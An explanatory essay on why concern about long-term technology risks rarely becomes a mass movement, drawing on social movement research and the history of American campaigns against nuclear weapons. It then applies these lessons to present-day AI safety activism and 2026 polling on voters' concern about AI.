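# Building public movements around long-term technology risks: obstacles, internal disagreement and framing

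## What turns worry about a technology into a movement?

A social movement is many people and groups acting together over time, largely outside formal politics, to bring about or prevent a change. Most of the famous ones fought a wrong that their members could see. But since 1945, scientists, engineers and activists have also tried to build movements against dangers that lay mainly in the future or were visible to few people: nuclear war, genetically modified crops, climate change and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

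A long-term technology risk is a serious harm that a technology could cause but that most people have never experienced, because it lies in the future or has little precedent. The gravest are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people tell pollsters they agree with campaigns against such risks, but few join them. One notable exception was the American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. In *Freeze AI!*, the journalist Lovely (2026) draws lessons from it for people who now campaign about AI.

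### Opinion, salience and mobilization

An opinion is what a person thinks about an issue, and salience is how important that issue is to the person, or to an electorate, compared with other issues. Mobilization is the step from holding an opinion to acting on it with others, for example by petitioning, voting, donating or marching. A voter can sincerely favour strict limits on a technology and tell a pollster so, but still choose a candidate because of rent and food prices, because the technology has low salience for them.

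A Dutch example shows how few of the people who oppose something may protest against it. In the 1980s NATO planned to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands, and the researchers Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied who protested. According to the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, 74 percent of the people they sampled opposed the missiles, and 4 percent went to a large demonstration against them. At most, then, about one opponent in eighteen attended, even though the Dutch peace movement was already active and recruiting for the event. Without those recruiters, the cause would have had the same majority support but no movement.

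*The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) divides joining a protest into four steps: a person has to sympathise with the cause, hear about the event, want to go, and be able to go. People drop out at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose 75 percent of a population sympathise and four in ten get through each of the three later steps. Just under 5 percent would then attend (0.75 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and winning everyone over to the cause would raise that only to 6.4 percent. This is why Klandermans separates consensus mobilization (getting people to agree) from action mobilization (getting them to turn up), and why a campaign can do the first very well and still have a low turnout.

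People drop out even when an action takes little effort. In a later study of a Dutch petition against the missiles, 18.2 percent of those who had intended to sign changed their minds within months, and 14.8 percent of the rest never signed. About seven in ten of those who had intended to sign therefore did. Weak commitment, too little support from friends and family, and a lack of contact with anyone who had signed held the others back.

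Part of this difficulty is what economists and sociologists call a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from a joint effort but each person gains by leaving the work to others. Clean air, for example, benefits people whether or not they campaigned for it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that for this reason few people will take on such work on their own.

In March 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made more than 150,000 people leave home for a time. Some residents formed a group to keep the plant shut and watch over the clean-up. *Micromobilization* reports that 13 percent of the residents who shared those goals took part. That low figure seems to fit Olson's free-rider theory, but the reasons the others gave fit it rather badly. The largest share, 26 percent, had not known the group existed, 18 percent mentioned family and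 personal preoccupations, and only 5 percent thought others could do the job. People may not like to admit to that last reason, but the first is hard to explain away, and it points to a problem of organisation more than to selfishness.

### Four accounts of why movements arise

The oldest account holds that people protest because they have grievances. They are suffering, or they feel cheated of what they think they deserve. Some grievances build up slowly. Others, which researchers call "suddenly imposed", come from an unexpected threat to people's rights or circumstances, such as an accident at the local reactor. But critics in the 1970s argued, in van Stekelenburg and Klandermans's summary, that "grievances abound while protest does not". Grievances alone therefore cannot explain why people protest.

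In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, the sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977) cited several studies that had found little or no link between deprivation and willingness to take part. They therefore turned to resources: money, labour, facilities and legitimacy. They proposed to assume that any society has enough discontent to support a movement, provided the movement is well organised and has powerful backers. Their example is Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for the elderly. Elderly people needed money for medical care, but they formed a lobby only after the bill was already before Congress, when the trade union federation AFL-CIO created a group to organise them.

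McCarthy and Zald also supplied useful labels. Adherents believe in a movement's goals, and constituents give it time or money. Conscience constituents are those who will not benefit directly themselves, like the white Northern liberals who supported the civil rights movement in the South. McCarthy and Zald used "social movement" unusually, to mean the shared preferences alone, so by their definition the Dutch 74 percent was a movement before anyone marched. The practical task is to turn adherents into constituents, which takes staff and funds. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, complains that grassroots AI groups have received far less support than other parts of the field. Gates founded one such group and is appealing for donations, so has a stake in the claim, but it is what the resource account would lead us to expect.

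Charles Tilly, Doug McAdam and Sidney Tarrow looked instead at the political system. In their account, people mobilize when they have an opening, for example when rulers quarrel among themselves, allies gain office, the police become less harsh, or a court or parliament becomes willing to listen. Tilly argued that even revolutions grow out of a population's ordinary political struggles rather than a passing surge of discontent. Political opportunity explains why the same grievance has different results in different countries, which is hard to explain with the other accounts. In 1986, Herbert Kitschelt showed this for protests against nuclear power. The weakness of the political opportunity account is that, in hindsight, almost anything that preceded a movement can be called an opening.

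The fourth account concerns meaning, specifically how a movement frames its issue. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides a frame into a diagnosis of what is wrong and who is responsible, a remedy, and a call to action that gives people reasons to join. The choice of culprit narrows the range of sensible remedies, so campaigners who blame different causes will not easily agree on what to demand. In the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, groups agreed that nuclear war was the danger but fought bitterly over its main cause. They variously blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated international order, the United States, the Soviet Union, and both superpowers together.

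A call to action can backfire if it dwells on the threat. Benford found that disarmament activists gave one another four kinds of reasons to act: the threat is severe, it is urgent, action can work, and action is a duty. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they believed that they could change anything, and they leaned on duty to make up for it. This matters for any fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Message tests, which are experiments or surveys that compare how people respond to different wordings or themes, can help show whether a given appeal rouses people or numbs them.

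Most researchers now combine these accounts, which conflict less than their authors' quarrels suggest. The evidence is mostly correlational, as van Stekelenburg and Klandermans concede. People who feel effective tend to protest more, but they may feel effective because they already belong to an active group. Checklists built from this research deserve similar caution. In mid-2025, the research group Social Change Lab assessed AI against five ingredients (grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story, resources and political openings) in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*. It found most of them lacking and concluded that there was no movement. Sixteen months later, a coalition was calling Americans to a national walkout over AI. The missing ingredients may have developed in the meantime, or a movement may be able to start without all five.

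### Why a future harm is a harder cause

The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, the first mass protest of the American civil rights movement, drew on people who met segregation every day and knew its other victims personally. Many of them also worshipped together, so when local clergy took the lead, church collections could pay for the protest and people could plan it at church meetings. A campaign about a long-term technology risk has few of these advantages. The victims are mostly future people or people whom nobody can yet name, so they have no shared institution through which to organise. A campaign on behalf of later generations must therefore rely almost entirely on what McCarthy and Zald call conscience constituents, supporters who do not stand to benefit directly from its success. Such campaigns also face psychological distance, which is how far away an event feels in time, place, likelihood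 or resemblance to one's own life. This distance depends only partly on the facts. Campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years count themselves and their children among the victims, but still find that their neighbours treat the subject as remote.

Success is also hard to demonstrate. Anyone could see a desegregated bus, but campaigners who may have prevented a war cannot show recruits or sceptics that it would otherwise have happened. This is a serious handicap, because people join more readily when they think that joining works. A campaign can reduce this handicap by setting visible goals along the way, such as a treaty or a cancelled deployment. The Dutch marchers did something similar. They did not need to believe that they would stop the missiles, only that they would push their government to work against the arms race.

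The public learns about the risk from an engineered virus or an AI system largely through specialists, whereas no one in Montgomery needed an expert to tell them what was wrong with the buses. It is uncertain how much this reliance on specialists keeps people from taking part. Around Three Mile Island, just 2 percent of the sympathisers who did not take part gave the technical complexity of the issue as their reason. But an accident had already happened there, so residents did not have to take an expert's word for the danger.

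Trust is even harder to win when the specialists who warn about a technology also build it, as physicists did with the atomic bomb and AI companies do now. They know the technology from the inside, which makes them credible, but their position also gives people reason to distrust them. *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, tried to acknowledge both the danger and the reasons for distrust after company leaders called for a pause. The specialists' dual role also makes it harder to assign blame, because the people giving the warning may have caused the problem. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), based on 57 interviews with people who work in AI, found that deciding who is responsible for the technology's effects on society was one of four problems interviewees repeatedly struggled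 with.

### Who campaigns about AI

People who worry about AI fall roughly into two camps. "AI safety" is the usual name for work on the danger that more capable future systems will escape human control or help to cause a catastrophe. "AI ethics" deals mainly with harm that existing systems do, such as biased decisions, surveillance and wrongful arrests. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software picked him out. The camps overlap. Fight for the Future, which has run prominent campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare, wants companies to answer for past harm and rules to prevent future harm. Still, the two camps have different histories and often different priorities.

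AI safety advocates first sought change through experts, officials and company staff (an inside strategy) rather than through public pressure (an outside strategy). Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how, for years, they took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks, while the few street protests were small. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, explained this by saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

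The groups that chose the outside strategy differ in what they ask for. PauseAI, an international volunteer network, wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says the group already has worried experts and public support, and attributes the lack of a pause to the race between companies and countries, a lack of urgency, and human psychology. PauseAI US, its American counterpart, is open to anyone who supports the proposed pause, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. Stop AI demands that governments permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. ControlAI, which started in Britain, presses legislators for binding limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Both ControlAI and PauseAI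 signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with a teachers' union, an actors' union and a body of Christian leaders.

The Freeze AI Now coalition is the broadest of these efforts. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the campaign's own page, lists partners including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen. The coalition called the walkout for October 20, 2026, and activists rallied that day outside the headquarters of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress.

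Allies on that scale bring numbers that specialists could never raise alone, but they also create a risk of movement capture, in which members or allies with other priorities take over the movement's aims. Tactics are risky too. Confrontational groups can raise or lower support for moderate groups in the same cause, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. A campaign may also provoke a backlash that leaves it with less support or stronger opponents. Some of that opposition may be astroturfing, a campaign organised and paid for from above but presented as if ordinary people had started it.

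## What did the campaigns against nuclear weapons achieve, and why did they fade?

Americans have built three large campaigns against nuclear weapons, just after the Second World War, around 1960 and in the early 1980s. Each faded within a few years, although the weapons remained. Both superpowers kept expanding their arsenals from the mid-1960s to the late 1970s, when there was the least protest, so the size of the danger explains little about when people protested.

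### The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1947

The first campaigners against nuclear weapons were physicists in the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to develop the bomb. During the war, some of them warned officials that an arms race would follow. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to talk to the Soviet Union about the project, and Churchill responded that Bohr "ought to be confined". These efforts took place in secret, and all of them failed (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021, *Once More Into the Breach*).

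After Hiroshima the physicists could speak openly, and they soon began to campaign against the May-Johnson bill. The bill, introduced in Congress in October 1945, would have put all atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts, with up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy. Scientists at the Manhattan Project's four main sites already knew one another from their war work, and within a month they had agreed to send representatives to Washington. The science writer Garisto describes a string of physicists arriving "to wine and dine and win politicians to their cause". Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. A rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put civilians in charge.

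This was a real victory, but it was hardly the work of a mass movement. A few dozen experts had persuaded politicians to replace one bill with another. Their own working lives were at stake, and few other people could claim to know much about the subject. Their larger aim was international control, under which a world body would regulate atomic weapons and the materials for making them. That required Stalin's agreement as well as Congress's.

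The United States proposed a version of international control, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union responded with a counterproposal, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this failure "overdetermined". Stalin had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb, and many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the American government would also have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. Public opinion had some influence, but not enough to produce an agreement that neither government much wanted. Domestic pressure made Truman endorse the principle of international control before his secretary of state had tried to get Soviet concessions in return.

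The scientists nevertheless took their case to the public. The new Federation of American Scientists summed up the choice in the title of a 1946 book of essays, *One World or None*. Einstein chaired an Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which aimed to raise $1 million for leaflets, lectures and films. They had many people to persuade. In October 1945 only 17 percent of Americans wanted the United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs, although 67 percent liked the vaguer idea that the great powers should agree never to use them in war.

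From late summer 1946, at the scientists' request, popular radio programmes such as *Quiz Kids* and *Amos 'n' Andy* carried messages about atomic energy. One announcer compared ignorance of the subject to a keg of dynamite under the listener. The announcers suggested that listeners read the newspapers and form discussion groups. Melillo, in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, argues that giving listeners so little to do was the campaign's fatal weakness. The scientists assumed that people who knew the facts would act on them, and they disagreed about the remedy, with some wanting a stronger United Nations and others a world government. They also failed to raise enough money for a pamphlet that would have explained more.

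Melillo goes further and treats the campaign as a missed chance to prevent the arms race, which puts too much weight on some radio scripts. The Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946, before the first of them aired. Fear without a remedy more plausibly did harm in another way, because a frightened public can want a bigger arsenal as easily as a treaty. Reports of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 reduced support for international cooperation. By 1947 a majority told pollsters both that atomic bombs made war less likely and that they would be willing to start an atomic war. The sociologist Meyer dates the end of this first wave to the point when fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war. The spy scandals and the quarrels over Europe could explain that shift without the scientists' warnings. But the warnings did little to prevent it, because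 they gave frightened people nothing specific to support.

### The test ban and the quiet after 1963

In the 1950s nuclear weapons became a public issue again, this time as a health concern. American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, a product of the explosions, was turning up in wheat and milk, so parents could feel threatened without imagining a future war.

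The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which peace activists founded in 1957, ran an advertisement that showed the famous paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In 1961, Women Strike for Peace brought out fifty thousand women in sixty cities. In Britain, Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* reports, the marches from the weapons centre at Aldermaston drew up to 150,000 people. Unlike the radio campaign of 1946, the movement had a specific demand that governments could meet, an end to nuclear tests. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt in testing then in force.

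In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The campaign deserves part of the credit, though opposition to testing also rose and fell with US-Soviet relations, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given the American and Soviet leaders their own reasons to compromise. The treaty worked as a health measure but did little for arms control, since the United States carried out more tests in the five years after it than in the five years before.

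The movement then collapsed. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 percent did. The Student Peace Union's conventions had once attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Boyer (1984) tried to explain the collapse.

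Boyer found three common explanations for public apathy inadequate. One was that the danger had shrunk, but the arsenals had grown. Another came from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who held that people go numb when a threat is too large to bear. Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Boyer saw some merit in the last two, but both numbing and military influence were as present in 1960 as in 1970, so neither can explain what changed in between. A useful test for any theory of public apathy is whether it can explain that change, and Boyer proposed five causes that he thought could.

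The simplest explanation is that people believed the risk had fallen. A series of treaties gave an impression of progress, and relations with Moscow had in fact improved, so war looked less likely even as nuclear arsenals grew. This explanation is the best supported of the five, because the timing fits and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave much the same one as early as January 1964.

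Boyer also argued that the danger had lost its immediacy. With tests underground, there were no more mushroom clouds on television and no new fallout in the milk. The government played down civil defence, and novelists and film-makers turned to other subjects. This is plausible too, but, as Boyer noted, less coverage made people think about the bomb less, which in turn reduced coverage further. One experiment suggests that vivid material can reverse the effect for a while. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and immediately afterwards the students were more strongly opposed to nuclear war. Boyer wondered how long that lasted, and compared the students to drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident and speed up again a few miles later.

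The third cause, the appeal of the "peaceful atom", has weaker support. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap power, medical wonders and a "junkless society", and Boyer thought such hopes crowded out the image of the bomb. However, most of the evidence comes from people promoting nuclear power, so it mainly shows what they wanted the public to feel. The "peaceful atom" programme also began in 1953 and did not prevent the protests of the following decade, although Boyer replied that it gathered momentum only in the mid-1960s.

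Nuclear strategy became harder to follow and more reassuring. A small group of experts at research institutes developed it using computer simulations and game theory, and few citizens felt able to argue with them. Their central doctrine was deterrence, which holds that neither side will attack if the other can still destroy it in return. On this view, large arsenals might even make people safer. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did most to publicise the doctrine in 1967, after public concern had already collapsed, so it can help explain why concern stayed low but not the initial collapse.

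Boyer's fifth cause was the Vietnam War and the student radicals of the New Left. In a 1969 poll, 63 percent of Americans named Vietnam among the country's most important problems, and 2 percent named the danger of nuclear war. SANE's leaders also turned their attention to Vietnam. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

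The radicals had begun to leave before the war escalated. SANE drove many students away in 1960 by barring communists from membership after a senator accused it of harbouring them. Students for a Democratic Society, the leading New Left group, sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods and found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race. Its leaders also worried less about nuclear war because, much like the deterrence theorists, they assumed that the government's managers were too rational to let one happen.

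The treaty and the disappearance of fallout probably started the decline, and the other causes prolonged it. The best evidence for this is the timing. When the Student Peace Union disbanded, the treaty was only months old and the tests had just gone underground, but few nuclear power plants were running and the main escalation in Vietnam was still a year away. The British movement faded in the same years, which also points to causes that the two countries shared. Some doubt remains because Boyer relied heavily on what journalists and disappointed campaigners wrote at the time, and their accounts are better evidence that the public went quiet than of why it did.

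If this reading is right, the campaign faded partly because it had won. Much of its support came from concern about harm that people could already measure, and the treaty removed that harm but left the greater danger in place.

### The nuclear freeze

By the end of the 1970s, relations between the superpowers were deteriorating again. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the Senate failed to ratify a new arms treaty, and President Carter approved plans for a limited nuclear war. Peace groups were active but scattered among many causes.

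In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student in arms control, spoke to a coalition that wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. She told its members that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that both countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

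Forsberg designed the demand to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. It was simple because most of the public avoided campaigns against single weapons, which led to technical and numerical arguments, as the *Call* argued in a passage that Lovely quotes. A two-sided halt would also preserve the existing balance, so opponents could not easily call it surrender. The Senate had already endorsed a more limited freeze in 1970. Forsberg added a clear statement for the public and a plan to build support in stages, first among peace groups, then among large national organisations and "Middle America", and only after that in elections.

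A protester who was jailed for actions at a weapons laboratory recalled in Waging Nonviolence that this moderation made many in those circles distrust the campaign, which seemed more interested in halting the arms race than in abolishing the weapons. Critics on the right thought it naive, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it "a false answer to the very real problems of nuclear weapons". The campaign's simple slogan also left open how a freeze would be verified. Satellites could watch missile sites, but The Texas Observer (1982) reported that experts disagreed about whether anyone could verify a halt to warhead production.

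The freeze went to voters sooner than Forsberg's colleagues wanted. Local activists in western Massachusetts, including Randy Kehler, who had been imprisoned for resisting the Vietnam draft, collected over 12,000 signatures and put it on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980. It won by 59 percent to 41. The historian Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in thirty of the thirty-three communities that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day. The organisers took this as proof that the idea could win support from both parties' voters.

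The campaign for a nuclear freeze spread quickly. In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that voted on a freeze supported it. On June 12, between 700,000 and a million people marched and rallied in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and lost only in Arizona. About 18 million people voted on it, and roughly 60 percent were in favour.

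These results are impressive, but they also show that some of the support was soft. National polls in 1982 and 1983 put support for a freeze at about 72 percent, well above the share that voted for it. In California, where supporters spent around $2 million on advertisements and the White House and its allies campaigned against the measure, it passed by only 52 percent to 48. The comparison is rough because the states that voted were not a perfect sample of the country, but it suggests that many people who liked the idea were open to argument once they heard the other side.

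Existing organisations did much of the recruiting. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, counts hundreds of national organisations that endorsed the freeze, including associations of nurses, school administrators and paediatricians as well as 25 trade unions. Many had never taken a position on defence before. Physicians for Social Responsibility and the Union of Concerned Scientists explained what a nuclear war would do.

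The churches mattered even more, because they offered moral standing and a place to meet every week. The Catholic bishops never formally endorsed the campaign's proposal, but in 1983 they used almost the same words to call for "immediate bilateral agreements" to halt testing, production and deployment. Their call worried the White House, because Reagan had won the Catholic vote by a single point in 1980. Evangelical leaders were divided, with Billy Graham for a freeze and Jerry Falwell against it, but in a Gallup poll, evangelicals favoured it by more than three to one.

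The Reagan administration probably led more people to support a nuclear freeze than anyone else did. The *Call* appeared before the 1980 election and at first attracted little notice. Then officials began to talk about nuclear war as something the country could fight and survive. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Congress that the United States might fire a nuclear weapon in Europe "for demonstrative purposes", and a defence official promised that "everybody's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around". By September 1981, 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility. In a *Newsweek* poll the following March, 60 percent favoured a freeze, although 43 percent had not yet heard of the campaign for one. The government had made people afraid, and Forsberg had already proposed a response that they could understand the first time they heard it.

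The most famous depiction of that fear came late, on 20 November 1983, when ABC broadcast *The Day After* to nearly 100 million viewers. The film showed a nuclear war as people in Lawrence, Kansas, might experience it. Reagan, who saw it in advance, wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". White House staff drew up 26 possible responses. They decided to concede the horror and argue that it showed why the country needed deterrence and Reagan's arms proposals. Secretary of State George Shultz made that case in an interview straight after the broadcast, and a friendly lobby group held 110 press conferences the next morning.

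The film's large audience is weak evidence that it changed many minds. Most Americans already supported a freeze, so it had few people left to win over on that question. It did not revive the campaign either. The Senate rejected a freeze resolution that same month, and press coverage of the movement dropped quickly after 1983. As in 1946, fear did not determine which remedy people would choose, and this time the administration had one ready.

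### Why the freeze did not decide the 1984 election

Every major Democratic candidate for president in 1984 endorsed the freeze, and the party put it in its platform. Reagan then beat Walter Mondale in a landslide. Maar attributes this to what politicians did with the idea once they took it up. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution that left the two governments to decide "when and how" a freeze should happen. The following week Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Because the resolution was not binding, members could tell voters they supported the freeze while continuing to fund the arms race.

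Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, adds that the campaign had planned to spend several years building local strength before approaching Congress. When sympathetic legislators introduced resolutions in 1982, it had little choice but to go along. The idea had become popular enough to enter national politics before its supporters were strong enough to punish anyone who weakened it.

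The administration was also borrowing from the movement. One White House aide advised in 1982 that it would have to adopt the "freeze language" to win over any significant part of the movement. In March 1983, while the House was debating its resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against incoming missiles. Maar thinks the campaign never recovered, because the plan gave people a way to oppose nuclear war while supporting the president. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made a bargain with Moscow less attractive. By the 1984 election, Reagan was saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

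A simpler reason may also be that the freeze had wide support but mattered too little to most supporters to decide their vote for president. This was already visible in western Massachusetts in 1980, when many people voted for both the freeze and Reagan on the same day. The campaign took this as a sign of strength, which it was in a referendum, but it was a weakness in a presidential election. A proposal that offends almost nobody is easy to support, and for the same reason candidates who oppose it seldom lose many votes.

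Cortright objects to calling 1984 a defeat. Membership of SANE and similar groups kept rising, and in the following years lobbyists persuaded Congress to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50 and later to stop paying for nuclear tests. Cortright is not a neutral source, since he once led SANE, but the votes in Congress are on record. The freeze campaign did shrink, and it merged with SANE in 1987.

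### Did the protests change arms control?

Wittner makes the strongest claim for the movement, that by the early 1990s it had secured its objectives. The White House took it seriously. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that officials saw the nuclear freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Reagan first said publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war in April 1982, about a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution. In the autumn of 1983 he told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", it might be time to go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. This remark is the best single piece of evidence for Wittner's case, because Reagan explicitly connects the political pressure with a change of policy.

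Other historians credit Reagan. Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, write that he had long hated nuclear weapons and wanted to get rid of them. Maar replies that Reagan left most nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control, so his private conviction cannot explain the change without outside pressure. The two accounts can be combined, since protest could have made it politically useful for Reagan to act on a belief he already held. The remark to Shultz fits that reading well.

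Mikhail Gorbachev's role is a stronger reason to doubt that the movement brought about arms reductions. The protests peaked from 1982 to 1984, when the superpowers signed no major agreement to reduce their nuclear weapons. The agreements came after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Wittner answers that the movement also influenced Gorbachev, who met its leaders often and followed their advice on halting Soviet nuclear tests and removing missiles from Europe. Gorbachev said in 1988 that the new Soviet thinking had "absorbed the conclusions and demands" of antiwar organisations, among others, but he was speaking to an American newspaper at a time when he had strong reasons to court Western opinion.

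The movement probably changed what Reagan could say in public, helped bring his administration into negotiations and made some weapons harder to fund. The large reductions probably also required a willing partner in Moscow. Wittner gives the campaign too much credit when he claims it achieved its goals, because the Soviet Union was falling apart at the time.

The gains have not lasted well. After the Cold War ended, public concern waned and many scientists moved on to other subjects. In a 2020 survey, two-thirds of Americans agreed that no country should be allowed to have nuclear weapons, but Mian and colleagues, who are trying to organise physicists again, call this support "mostly passive". In June 2025 the Arms Control Association's *A New Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race*, whose title borrows from Forsberg's, warned that the last treaty reducing American and Russian arsenals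 would expire in early 2026, with no talks under way to replace it.

### A technology with no Hiroshima

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history with AI in mind, but they say where the comparison fails. After August 1945, everyone knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. The worst accidents feared from AI have no such example and can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic. A campaign about AI therefore has to persuade people that the danger exists, which campaigners against the bomb rarely had to do.

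Even so, Hiroshima helped the nuclear campaigns less than one might expect. In October 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombing. People still remembered it during the quiet years after 1963, so by Boyer's own test that memory cannot explain why they protested at some times and not at others. The later waves of protest grew out of recent concerns closer to home, such as strontium in milk or a president who talked about limited nuclear war. A technology without a Hiroshima can still cause that kind of alarm. But the nuclear alarms drew on what people already knew. The official's remark about shovels frightened people because they could picture what the shovels were for, and they have no comparable picture in mind when the head of an AI company makes a careless remark.

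The demand for a freeze is also harder to apply to AI, although the coalition behind the AI walkout of October 2026 has borrowed the word. In 1982 two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons, ordinary people had no use for them, and satellites could count many of the missiles, though experts still argued about verification. Private companies build most AI, it is spread across the world, and a great many people use it. A halt would be harder to verify and would require the public to give something up.

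The way the campaigns lost momentum seems likely to carry over better to AI, because it depended more on politics than on the weapons. Legislators can endorse an AI pause in a non-binding resolution, as the House did with the nuclear freeze in 1983, and an administration can respond to the same fear with its own remedy. Partial success may be the greatest risk. The test-ban treaty got fallout out of milk by moving the tests underground, and the public soon forgot about them. A law that ended the most visible harms of present AI systems could similarly reduce public concern while companies kept developing more dangerous systems out of sight.

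## Why do people who expect a disaster give it so little priority?

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters about AI. About 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that exactly a quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

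By subtraction, about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of all other voters, so expecting extinction made little difference to how high a person ranked AI. These estimates come from small differences between rounded numbers, but even the most generous rounding gives only one in nine among those who expected extinction. Most people who ranked AI highly seem to have had something other than extinction in mind.

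The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement. A voter who can name only two top issues may care a good deal about a third. Some people may also have called extinction likely to express a general dislike of AI, or while thinking of the distant future. But even if only one in three of those who called extinction likely meant it seriously, they would make up 9 percent of the electorate, more than the share who put AI in their top two for any reason.

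### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Measured salience depends heavily on how many issues a poll lets each person choose. Gallup (2026) asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From January to July, answers about computers and technology reached 1 percent once, in April, and otherwise stayed below half a percent. In July the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer that at least 4 percent of voters gave, and AI is not among them.

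An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC let people choose more freely, and 35 percent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Sanders and Catalini's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress. That put AI laws level with investigating the Trump administration and slightly behind reducing the budget deficit. About eight in ten wanted Congress to prioritise the cost of living.

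Most of the difference between 6 percent in June and 35 percent in October probably comes from the questions rather than from a surge in concern. In the October poll, 85 percent chose the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care and 64 percent the war with Iran, so the average person chose more than three of the five issues, counting AI. A voter who ranks AI fourth would count towards the 35 percent but not the 6 percent.

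Worry about particular effects of AI has grown more clearly. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that the share of American workers who fear that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20 to 27 percent in a year. Over about the same period, the share of Americans very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41 to 53 percent, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

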